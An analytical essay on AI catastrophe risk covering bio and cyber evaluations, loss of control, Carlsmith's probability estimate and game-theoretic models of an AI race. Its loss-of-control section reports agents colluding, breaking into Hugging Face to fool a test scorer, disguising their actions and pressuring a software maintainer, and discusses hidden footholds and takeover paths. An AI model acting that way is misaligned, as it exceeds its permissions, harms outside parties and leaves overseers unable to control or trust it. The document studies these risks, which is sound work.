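For AI to help cause a biological catastrophe, a person or group must want to kill a very large number of people, and AI must give them a skill they lack. They must then succeed in a real laboratory, and the outbreak must spread faster than governments can contain it. Most of the evidence is about whether AI can supply the skill. The best models beat experts on written tests of biology, but laboratory work also requires skills that are hard to learn from text, such as keeping living cells free of contamination.

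In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial to test whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Of these participants, 77 were randomly assigned to use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 could search the internet but couldn't use AI.

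The main measure was whether a participant finished all three central tasks. Four of the people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of those without it (6.6%). The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with only nine successes the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% confidence interval ranges from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

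There were hints of a modest benefit. AI users did better on four of the five tasks, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main measure. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, and AI users became less convinced over the eight weeks that the models were helping them.

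The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into virologists. It is much weaker evidence about 2026 models, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial of them. The trial also didn't include trained biologists, who might know which of a model's suggestions to ignore. Five beginners finished the central tasks without AI, so lack of skill may be less of a barrier than people assume, although the tasks cover only part of what an attack would need.

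The evidence on hacking is more worrying. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on short puzzles that each require one skill, and on simulated networks where a model must chain many steps together. No model could solve the expert-level puzzles before April 2025, but Claude Mythos Preview has since solved 73% of them. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. GPT-5.5 was the second, succeeding in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Like every earlier model, GPT-5.5 failed a separate simulation of an industrial control system. That failure matters because an attack that kills people would probably have to reach such systems, which run power stations and water plants.

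AISI acknowledges that its simulated networks are easier targets than well-defended real ones, because they have no active defenders and a model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that AISI also told Mythos Preview to attack and gave it access to the network. The results are therefore evidence of what a model could do for a human attacker against a weak target. Nobody has tested whether such an attack could grow into an event that kills a large part of humanity.

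Developers can monitor and block misuse of models that run on their own computers, but not misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download. In 2025 AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier, and its later tests found a smaller gap. AISI doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps in capability by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If they do, safeguards on the leading models will have given defenders only months to prepare.

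Killing many people is also much easier than killing everyone. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* discusses a 2025 study in which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads, though hundreds of millions of people or more might die. RAND did consider it plausible that AI could cause extinction by secretly producing very potent greenhouse gases on a huge scale. The article questions this distinction, since an AI that could secretly take over so much industry could presumably build more warheads too. But a nuclear war that killed a billion people would still be a catastrophe, so doubts about extinction do not affect much of the short-horizon claim.

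### Loss of control

People could lose control of an AI system even if nobody involved is malicious. For this to cause a catastrophe, the system would have to pursue a goal its developers didn't intend and act on it outside the limits they set. It would then have to avoid correction until people could no longer regain control, and have enough power for that to affect a large part of humanity. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented example of an unintended goal leading an AI system to act outside its limits.

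While OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions by the agents. Most attempts failed, but the agents still gained administrator access to internal systems and opened five customer datasets. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered its public models.

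Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days to find out why the agents had attacked Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they concluded that the agents did it mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

Nobody had asked the agents to cooperate, break into another company or deceive anyone. Ajeya Cotra wrote afterwards that some agents had risked failing their own tasks to help the group, and that in about 7% of the records the investigators examined, an agent had disguised what it was doing. This behaviour came from the goal of passing a test, which supports the philosopher Carlsmith's argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) that capable systems that plan well have a reason to seek power even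 if nobody designed them to, because power is useful for achieving almost any objective.

Other models have behaved in similar ways. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* mentions three occasions when Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems without permission. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that in routine tests at AISI, agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented fake people to pressure its maintainer. IST, an American security think tank, raises the possibility in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) that the leading developers' models have crossed the same capability threshold.

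GPT-6 Astra is the newest model AISI has reported on. In September, AISI found that in simulations the model made unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain (the shared code that other programs rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

None of this amounts to a lasting loss of control. Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the models behind the July attack never left OpenAI's computers, so someone could have stopped them by shutting those computers down. Most of the agents stopped at once on 12 July, for reasons nobody knows, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. But 80,000 Hours' timeline also shows that OpenAI noticed nothing until 19 July, when agents in a separate test broke into one of its own computer clusters.

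Breakthrough Journal has a mundane explanation for the attack. Training had rewarded cheating that went undetected, and OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks, a vast computing budget and a poorly secured test environment, with its commercial safeguards switched off. The article adds that there is no clear evidence that released models with reasonable safeguards behave dangerously. This may well be right, but it is reassuring only if developers can stop rewarding cheating they haven't noticed. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers don't think better security alone will prevent similar incidents.

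METR wants independent investigators to find out whether particular training runs caused such behaviour, and whether the developer's fixes would remove the cause. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR also asks whether an agent would have done something worse in different circumstances. The lack of an answer is probably the most important gap in the evidence, because an agent that will hack a company to pass a test might still stop well short of harming people.

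To keep control permanently, a system would also have to defeat people trying to stop it. Carlsmith lists what would help it, including spare computers to run copies on, money, automated factories, influence over people, and weapons. He doesn't think it would be certain to succeed. Laboratories and factories are hard to hide, and each serious incident would probably lead to product recalls, new laws and stricter safety standards. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work after the 2026 incidents. Carlsmith thinks such corrections could fail if capabilities rise so fast that people have little time to learn from each incident, or if systems hide their intentions until they are powerful.

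Cotra is more pessimistic about how much time is left. She judged that the July incident was more than halfway from the cheating developers had documented six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She also thought it likely that within six months agents would be able to keep a hidden foothold inside an AI company and use it to influence the training of later models. Her "halfway" is not based on a measurement, and her six-month estimate is only for the foothold. A hidden foothold would make the ability to shut AI systems down much less reassuring.

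### Handing over decisions for good

People could also lose control without any attack or escape. Companies and governments might delegate more decisions to AI because it is cheaper or better. Their staff would gradually lose the knowledge needed to check its work, until nobody could resume making those decisions without enormous disruption. If the systems then acted against people's interests, it would be too late to stop them.

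Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", according to Common Dreams. Carlsmith describes why a handover might seem safe until late in the process. A system with long-term goals might behave well for years, because people would detect and correct open resistance, and then resist once it was worth the risk. He also imagines a system with so many backup copies that people could remove it only by shutting down the internet or destroying every computer, so they might decide to live with it instead.

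There is plenty of evidence that people are delegating work to AI, including the steep rise in the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads. But such figures measure how much work AI does, not whether people could take it back. There seems to be no documented case of an organisation that tried to reclaim important decisions from AI and couldn't. A company could test how much it depends on AI by switching its AI off for a month and seeing which work stopped. For society as a whole, this route is probably too slow to account for much of the risk within five years. AI companies may be an exception if they hand over their research first.

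### Multiplying the steps

Each route requires several things to go wrong, so one way to estimate the risk is to give each a probability and multiply the probabilities. Carlsmith did this in April 2021 for loss of control by 2070. He was working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. Each of his probabilities assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
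|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks such as science or strategy | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| AI that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
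| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| That is an existential catastrophe, a drastic loss of humanity's future potential | 95% |

Multiplying them gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%, but his note gave no new figures for the individual premises.

The 5% combines the chance that such AI arrives with the chance that it then causes a catastrophe. Without the first premise, the other five multiply to about 8%. The second premise now looks close to certain, because companies already compete to sell AI agents. If it is treated as certain, Carlsmith's 2021 numbers for the remaining four give sufficiently capable AI roughly a 10% chance of leading to this kind of catastrophe by 2070. The chance within five or ten years would be lower, since the damage needs time to spread.

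When people multiply several probabilities, moderate disagreements at each step produce a wide gap in the totals. Suppose the steps are that AI becomes capable enough, that it pursues unintended goals, and that people fail to correct it. With invented numbers, a fairly relaxed person might calculate

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.05, or 5%,

while a more worried one calculates

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.336, or about 34%.

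The second person's numbers are only 1.6 to 2.4 times as high at each step, but the total is nearly seven times as high. Carlsmith's own low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

Critics think this method underestimates the chance of disaster because it hides correlations between the steps. Suppose that AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, there is a 90% chance that systems pursue unintended goals and a 90% chance that people then fail to correct them. If it is easy, both chances are 10%. Each step has an average probability of 50%, and multiplying these averages gives 25%. The correct answer is the average of 81% and 1%, or 41%, because a failure at the first step is evidence that AI is hard to control.

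Adding premises can also lower the overall probability estimate, since people hesitate to give any premise a probability close to 100%. And a catastrophe might happen even if one of the premises is false, for example through an AI-assisted terrorist attack.

Carlsmith raises most of these problems himself. His probabilities are conditional, so they account for correlation if he estimated them properly. In the example, the chance of the second failure given the first is 0.82, and 0.5 × 0.82 gives the correct 41%. But such estimates are hard to make because people struggle to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. He also redid the calculation with three premises and again got about 5%, but this is a weak check because he deliberately kept his answers consistent. He calls his total a lower bound to allow for other routes, and would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking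 that doesn't fit his premises. He does not include misuse.

Multiplying probabilities can exaggerate the danger just as easily. Someone who lists six things that must all go right to avoid disaster, and gives each an 80% chance, will conclude that disaster is 74% likely. The method is more useful for finding where two people disagree than for deciding how worried to be.

### The case for a slow transition

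Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed case against a sudden transformation, in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed the world gradually. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people and institutions then learn to use them. Each stage can move only so fast, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect transformative effects to take decades even if AI's capabilities keep improving quickly.

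The September 2025 guide to "AI as Normal Technology" notes that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. The share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% to 12% between 2023 and 2024. The journalist Derek Thompson, who admires "AI as Normal Technology", quotes the AI researcher François Chollet as saying that AI still can't do any job that existed in 2022 from start to finish without supervision.

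Their argument about safety is largely separate. They think people can keep AI under control even if its goals are imperfect, and that doing so doesn't look particularly hard. Many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They also predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, even a very capable system would lack some of the advantages it might need to take over.

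Yann LeCun objects mainly to an earlier step in the argument, because he doubts that language models can reach human-level intelligence at all. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, agrees that making them larger won't be enough, and dismisses recursive self-improvement as an idea that futurists have been promoting since the 1960s.

LeCun also argues that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. The Hugging Face attack weakens this argument, because the agents broke into a company without any such desire. LeCun could answer that OpenAI should have built better limits into its agents. But his reassurance depends on developers building those limits, and OpenAI, a leading developer, failed to do so.

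Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, has argued that something like AGI may already exist, but he doubts that AI is a serious danger. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, an interview with Mounk, he compares extinction by AI to an alien landing, which is possible but not worth worrying about, and says most of the fear comes from science fiction. The comparison isn't very persuasive, because people have already had to lock AI out of a computer network and nothing similar has happened with aliens.

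People who expect a fast transition reply that change could still speed up, even if it has been gradual so far. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive slowly at first, but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies.

A catastrophe could also happen before the whole economy adopts AI. A terrorist group needs only one suitable model, and one careless developer is enough for a hidden swarm of agents. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that risks materialise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, but the July attack came from a developer's internal test. They could count a test with a route to the internet as deployment, but that would weaken their advice to worry less about how fast developers improve their models, since more capable models would make such tests more dangerous. Slow institutions don't always provide protection either. Narayanan and Kapoor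 mention that air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, and an institution that takes decades to adopt AI might take as long to get rid of it.

The deepest disagreement is about recursive self-improvement. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, considers it a central issue. Narayanan and Kapoor think obstacles outside the technology would remain however good AI became at improving itself, though they admit in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Their guide also described the field as nowhere close to it, which is harder to believe after METR's findings at Anthropic.

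They add that if they are wrong, they will probably be completely wrong rather than slightly wrong. On their account, a sudden AI takeover is unlikely for decades, while on Kokotajlo's it could happen within a few years, so a date halfway between the two would fit neither.

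## The argument that competition rules out a pause

Many people who oppose a pause accept that AI might be dangerous. They still think stopping would be a mistake, because a rival would carry on and build the same technology first.

### The premises

The best-known versions of this argument are about China. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that the "single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance". Fortune (2023) reported that he closed the essay with a call for Western dominance and the words "We win, they lose." According to Fortune, he has also said that talk of China makes AI policy "a completely different conversation" in Washington. Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen's firm, said "We must win" in Semafor's *The US must win the AI race* (2025).

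Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the military version of this argument in 2024. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the survival of the free world was at stake. He thinks a safety treaty would be unstable because either side could abandon it and reach superintelligence before the other caught up.

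In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, warned in reply that a halt would "hand an enormous advantage to China" (quoted in Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 2026). He pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan to pursue superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

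Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Whoever builds superintelligence first will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.
2. Our rivals will keep going whether or not we stop.
3. No agreement would hold them back, because they could break it.
4. Losing the race would be worse than the extra danger that comes from racing.

Therefore we should not pause.

People rarely state the fourth premise, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. In public debate, people rely mostly on the second and third. NIPP, an American national security think tank, supports the third by claiming that China favours arms control on AI partly because it "intends to cheat" while the United States obeys the rules.

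Even if all four premises are true, they are only a reason not to pause alone.

### A race between two players

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show how bad a disaster must be before racing stops making sense. Suppose two equally capable rivals each decide whether to race or pause. Winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, it wins.

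Any racing brings a 15% chance of a disaster that costs both of them C. The unit is the winner's prize, so C = 5 means that the disaster is five times as bad as winning is good. These are one player's expected results:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.5 | −0.15C |
| Race | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

If the rival pauses, racing is better only when

0.85 − 0.15C > 0.5, or C < 0.35 / 0.15 ≈ 2.3.

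When C = 1, a player whose rival pauses expects 0.70 from racing and 0.5 from pausing. If the rival races, the player expects 0.275 from racing and −0.15 from pausing. Racing is better in both cases, so both players race, and each expects 0.275 instead of the 0.5 they would get if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off. People who say that competition makes a pause impossible usually have something like this in mind.

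When C = 5, racing against a rival that pauses is worth only 0.10, so a player that trusts its rival to pause will pause too. But if the rival races, racing is still better than pausing (−0.325 versus −0.75). Both pausing and both racing are now stable outcomes, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only its own choice. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma.

How much trust a player needs depends on C. If p is the chance that the rival pauses, pausing is the better bet when

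p > 0.425 / (0.075 + 0.15C).

That is 81% for C = 3, 52% for C = 5 and 27% for C = 10. A player that fears the disaster more can therefore accept a less trustworthy partner.

People disagree widely about C. When physicists discussed whether the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, Arthur Compton thought slavery under the Nazis would be better than taking that chance, so his C was enormous. Someone who considers Chinese dominance nearly as bad as extinction has a C close to zero.

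In this example, "pause" means a delay or a slower, safer approach, because one side still wins the prize after a mutual pause. Under a permanent ban, neither side would win it, and both would have to compare racing with life as it is now.

### The case for a trust dilemma

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence between the United States and China would be a trust dilemma. They reach this conclusion by accepting two assumptions of people who want to race: that superintelligence brings a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive.

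First, a state that saw its rival approaching such an advantage would have good reason to attack before the rival gained it. It might try sabotage or a limited strike on data centres. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

A state that avoided war would then have to control a system that it had built in a hurry and that was powerful enough to overwhelm a great power's armed forces. If it managed that, a handful of people would hold the same power over their own country. Katzke and Futerman think an American victory could end the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect.

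They express this in a table of payoffs. Each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, holding back has the higher expected payoff whenever the probability p that the rival holds back is above 1/9, because 10p is then greater than 2p + (1 − p). By that standard, even a government that is fairly suspicious of its rival should hold back.

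These numbers are only illustrative, and the conclusion depends almost entirely on the payoff of 2 for a lone victory. Aschenbrenner would presumably put a lone American victory above 10, which would turn the game back into a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman give good reasons to think that victory would be dangerous, but they don't show that it would be worth only a fifth as much as mutual restraint. Their own example of an American decision also favours racing. If the United States thinks its superintelligence has a 10% chance of escaping control, and that China has a 20% chance of building one if America doesn't, a government concerned only with national survival will build it.

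### Why a worse disaster may not stop a race

In the two-player example, if the rival races, racing beats pausing by 0.425, however large the loss from a disaster (C) is. A disaster is just as likely whether one player races or both do, and each player loses the same amount if it happens, so the expected loss cancels out of the comparison.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds the same effect in a more elaborate model, where players decide when to deploy AGI. He describes a "suicide region" in which rational players rush ahead even though they expect to lose by doing so, and finds that it grows as the disaster gets worse. In the simple example, two racers expect a loss once C passes about 2.8, yet neither would gain by stopping alone.

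This is compatible with a RAND study that seems to contradict it. As Tan summarises it, Lisa Abraham and colleagues found that cooperation can be stable once the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of building AGI first. RAND modelled the choice before a race begins, when the rival might still pause, while Tan assumes that the rival is already racing. The remaining disagreement is about whether the race has already gone too far for either side to expect restraint, which mathematics can't settle.

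Tan suggests two ways to shrink the region. The first is to make a developer that deploys unsafe AI pay for the damage. Because only that developer pays, the payment doesn't cancel out. Tan calculates that it would have to equal both players' combined losses. Nobody could collect it after an extinction, but he argues that liability would still deter a developer that can't tell in advance whether a failure would be survivable. The second is to share the prize, so that coming second matters less. Tan also predicts that smaller disasters won't slow the race, which fits poorly with the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic after this summer's incidents.

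The cancellation assumes that a second racer adds no danger, which could easily be wrong. Suppose each racer adds an independent 15% chance of disaster. Two racers then create a 27.75% chance, and a player facing a racing rival prefers to pause once C exceeds about 2.8. Above that level, pausing is better whatever the rival does. If every reckless developer is a separate source of danger, having one fewer reduces the risk even when the others continue.

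Roussel and colleagues reach a similar result by another route. In their model the disaster depends on how careful the winner was, and a state that pauses sometimes wins anyway. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium, and nobody has yet peer-reviewed the paper. Its model has four variables:

- the gap in capability between the frontrunner and the laggard
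- the winner's advantage, from 0 (the loser does just as well) to 1 (the winner takes everything)
- the cost of losing control of superintelligence, which is C in the example above
- uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence

These produce four outcomes. When C is low, both states race. When it is higher, the outcome depends on whether they trust each other, and when it is higher still, both pause even without trust. In the fourth outcome, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion", the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races to overtake it.

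For two equally capable states, their formulas give these thresholds:

| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty | Both race | Trust decides | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |

Greater uncertainty makes cutting corners less useful. A state that races beats an equally capable one that pauses about 82% of the time when uncertainty is 0.1, but only 68% of the time when it is 0.2.

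Subversion requires a large gap. If the frontrunner would win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, and the other variables are as in the top row, the laggard races alone for values of C between about 1.4 and 3.6. The frontrunner's lead allows it to be careful, but the laggard has little chance of winning unless it is reckless. A large American lead might therefore not make the world safer, even if it gave the United States time to slow down.

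The weakest part of the model is the 15% risk from racing. Roussel and colleagues base it loosely on surveys, including AI Impacts' 2023 survey, but those surveys had no question about how much danger racing adds compared with pausing. The researchers also assume that pausing removes the risk completely. If careful development still had a 10% chance of disaster, a pause would reduce the risk much less, and fewer values of C would justify it.

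### More rivals and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the earliest well-known model of an AI race. Any number of teams compete, each with some level of capability. Each team chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

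Three quantities determine the risk. The first is the number of teams, n. The second is enmity, e, which measures how much a team minds losing to another, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster). The third, μ, measures how much capability varies between teams. When μ is low, a team gains a lot by cutting corners.

In the simplest case no team knows how capable any team is, itself included. If a team reduces its precautions by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth the safety level s times e, so the team gains εse/μ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs ε/n. The two effects balance when

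s = μ / (en),

with a maximum of 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and it rises to 80%. If the two teams halve their enmity, they take full precautions and the risk disappears.

In this model, information about capabilities makes disaster more likely. When every team knows every team's capability, the leader is only as careful as its lead allows, which is not very careful in a close race. The chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% with two teams and from 80% to 83% with five. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance of capabilities was the safest condition in every case they studied.

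Their finding that adding teams increases the risk has an exception. If teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than cutting corners, adding teams reduces the risk. Only weak teams cut corners under those conditions, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

In the model, a disaster is never worse for a developer than losing to a bitter enemy, which in the two-player example is the same as setting C to 0. Most people would rather lose to a rival than die, so the model probably exaggerates how reckless developers would be.

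Adding players to the two-player example also makes a pause harder to achieve. If n equal players pause, each has only a 1/n chance of the prize, so racing alone is more tempting. With five players, racing alone is the better choice as long as C is below 4.3, compared with 2.3 for two. Each player also has to trust more rivals. A player that gives each of four rivals a 90% chance of pausing gives only a 66% chance that all four will.

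Roussel and colleagues use two players because few countries have the computers and talent to build superintelligence. That is reasonable for governments, but several American companies compete with one another as well as with China. They also note that governments aren't single players. A president facing an election may prefer a visible win this year to a safer world in ten years. A national law could reduce the number of players by binding every company in a country.

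### Racing and pacing over time

In all these simple models, players choose only once, whereas real developers release one AI system after another, watch each other and can change their minds. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), published 12 days after Amodei's call for pacing, examines whether two companies that care only about profit could slow down under these conditions without government help. Fudenberg is an economist at MIT and Koh is at Columbia.

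At every moment, each company chooses a speed between 0 (a full pause) and 1 (a race). Its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which stands for how much capability researchers and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Only while the leading company's capability is above the threshold do both companies face a hazard λ of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. In the full model, the hazard can grow as the leader gets further above the threshold, but a constant hazard is enough to show how the model works.

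A company's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both companies gain when they advance together. Each company discounts future profit at rate r.

Take r = 0.3, α = 0.6, β = 0.4 and g = 0.5, and let the unit of time be a year. Two tied companies start at the safety threshold, each earning 1 a year. If they pace, they advance at speed 0.5 and stay exactly on the threshold. Their profits grow at 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.1 a year, there is no hazard, and the present value of each company is

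1 / (0.3 − 0.1) = 5.

If they race, profits grow at 0.2 a year but the hazard applies, so each is worth

1 / (0.3 − 0.2 + λ) = 1 / (0.1 + λ).

The two are equal at λ = 0.1. Above that, both companies would be better off pacing. But a joint benefit doesn't by itself make pacing happen, as the prisoner's dilemma already showed. Fudenberg and Koh therefore work out which strategies each company would stick to, given what the other is doing. They find two cutoffs:

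(1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

(1 − g)α = 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3

| Hazard | Chance of disaster in a year | Value of racing | Value of pacing | What is stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.9% | 6.7 | 5 | Only racing |
| 0.2 | 18% | 3.3 | 5 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.4 | 33% | 2 | 5 | Only pacing |

Below 0.1, each company does better when both race than when both pace. A company that breaks away from joint pacing does at least as well as if both had raced, so any agreement to pace would fail.

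Between 0.1 and 0.3, pacing can last because each company sees at once if the other speeds up and can respond by racing. Breaking away would soon leave both in a race that neither wants. Racing is also stable if both companies already expect it. A company that slows down gives up its lead and is safer only briefly, until its rival catches up and passes the threshold. In an example with other numbers, Fudenberg and Koh value a company slightly ahead at 0.3448 if it races at once and 0.3396 if it slows down first while its rival never does. The difference is only about 1.5%, but it is enough to keep a profit-maximising company racing.

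When λ is above 0.3, racing at all times is no longer stable. A company with a small lead sets the frontier, so it can remove the danger for a while by slowing down, even if its rival doesn't. Each unit of capability it gives up lowers its proportional profit by 0.6 but reduces its total exposure to the hazard by λ / (1 − g), or 2λ, so slowing down is worth it when 2λ exceeds 0.6. Tan's cancellation doesn't apply because the leader's own choice changes the risk.

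These hazards are high. Jurkovic's forecast, which assumes that nobody slows down, implies a hazard of about 0.17 a year and would fall in the middle region. Hubinger's minimum of 0.011 would fall well within the first region, where only racing is stable. The comparison is rough because the values of r, α, β and g are invented, but it suggests that companies interested only in profit might need to believe in a large and immediate danger before they held back. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also cared about what a disaster would do to everyone else.

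Faster progress on safety also makes pacing easier. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.04 and 0.12, because companies that stay on the threshold give up less growth. At a hazard of 0.2, racing at all times would no longer be stable. Safety research can therefore slow a race even without a signed agreement.

Companies' willingness to pause also depends on how far capability already exceeds the safety threshold. If it is well above the threshold, existing models remain dangerous during a pause, and the companies lose growth while they wait. With the numbers above and a hazard of 0.2, two tied companies would accept a full pause if safety could catch up within about 1.6 years, and would otherwise race. On this reasoning, a company that thinks alignment research is five years behind could conclude that it is too late to stop, which would be rational for its shareholders but terrible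 for everyone else.

### When progress is hidden

Pacing in the middle region depends on each company noticing quickly when the other speeds up. In practice, companies use their newest models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay before the rival notices, during which a company can race in secret and build a lead. By the time the rival finds out and starts racing, the lead is permanent.

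With the same numbers and a hazard of 0.2, pacing lasts only if the delay is shorter than about 2.9 years. At a hazard of 0.12, barely above the lower cutoff, the limit falls to about six months. So the closer companies are to preferring a race, the sooner they must be able to detect cheating. Above 0.3, pacing can last whatever the delay, since a company would hold back even if it knew its rival was cheating.

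Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who can see unreleased models would shorten the delay. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing a rival is close encourages teams to cut corners, but the teams in their analysis choose only once. In a race that goes on for years, a company that knows what its rival is doing can also punish cheating, and the rival knows this. Evaluators could provide this information most safely by reporting only whether a company was keeping to the agreed pace, not how far ahead it was.

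### How big the prize is

The first premise of the competition argument is that the winner takes nearly everything. If the loser gets something too, racing becomes less attractive. Suppose the loser in the two-player example gets 0.5 instead of 0. Racing against a rival that pauses is then the better choice only if C is below about 0.7, compared with 2.3 before. For pausing to be the better choice at C = 5, a player needs only 25% confidence that its rival will pause, down from 52%.

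Katzke and Futerman point out that for superintelligence to give a country a decisive military advantage, it would have to improve military power too suddenly for the other side to keep up, and also defeat nuclear deterrence, so that a country that came second could no longer threaten to retaliate. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, considers whether AGI would change the nuclear balance at all, or mainly give more people the means to cause destruction. In the second case, coming first would offer little protection.

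The claim that the winner of an AI race will dominate the world is also in some tension with the claim that racing is fairly safe. AI that improves so fast that nobody can catch up is also the kind that developers would find hardest to control. Someone who expects slow, steady progress can reasonably think the danger is manageable, but should also expect rivals to stay close behind, as open-weight developers have so far.

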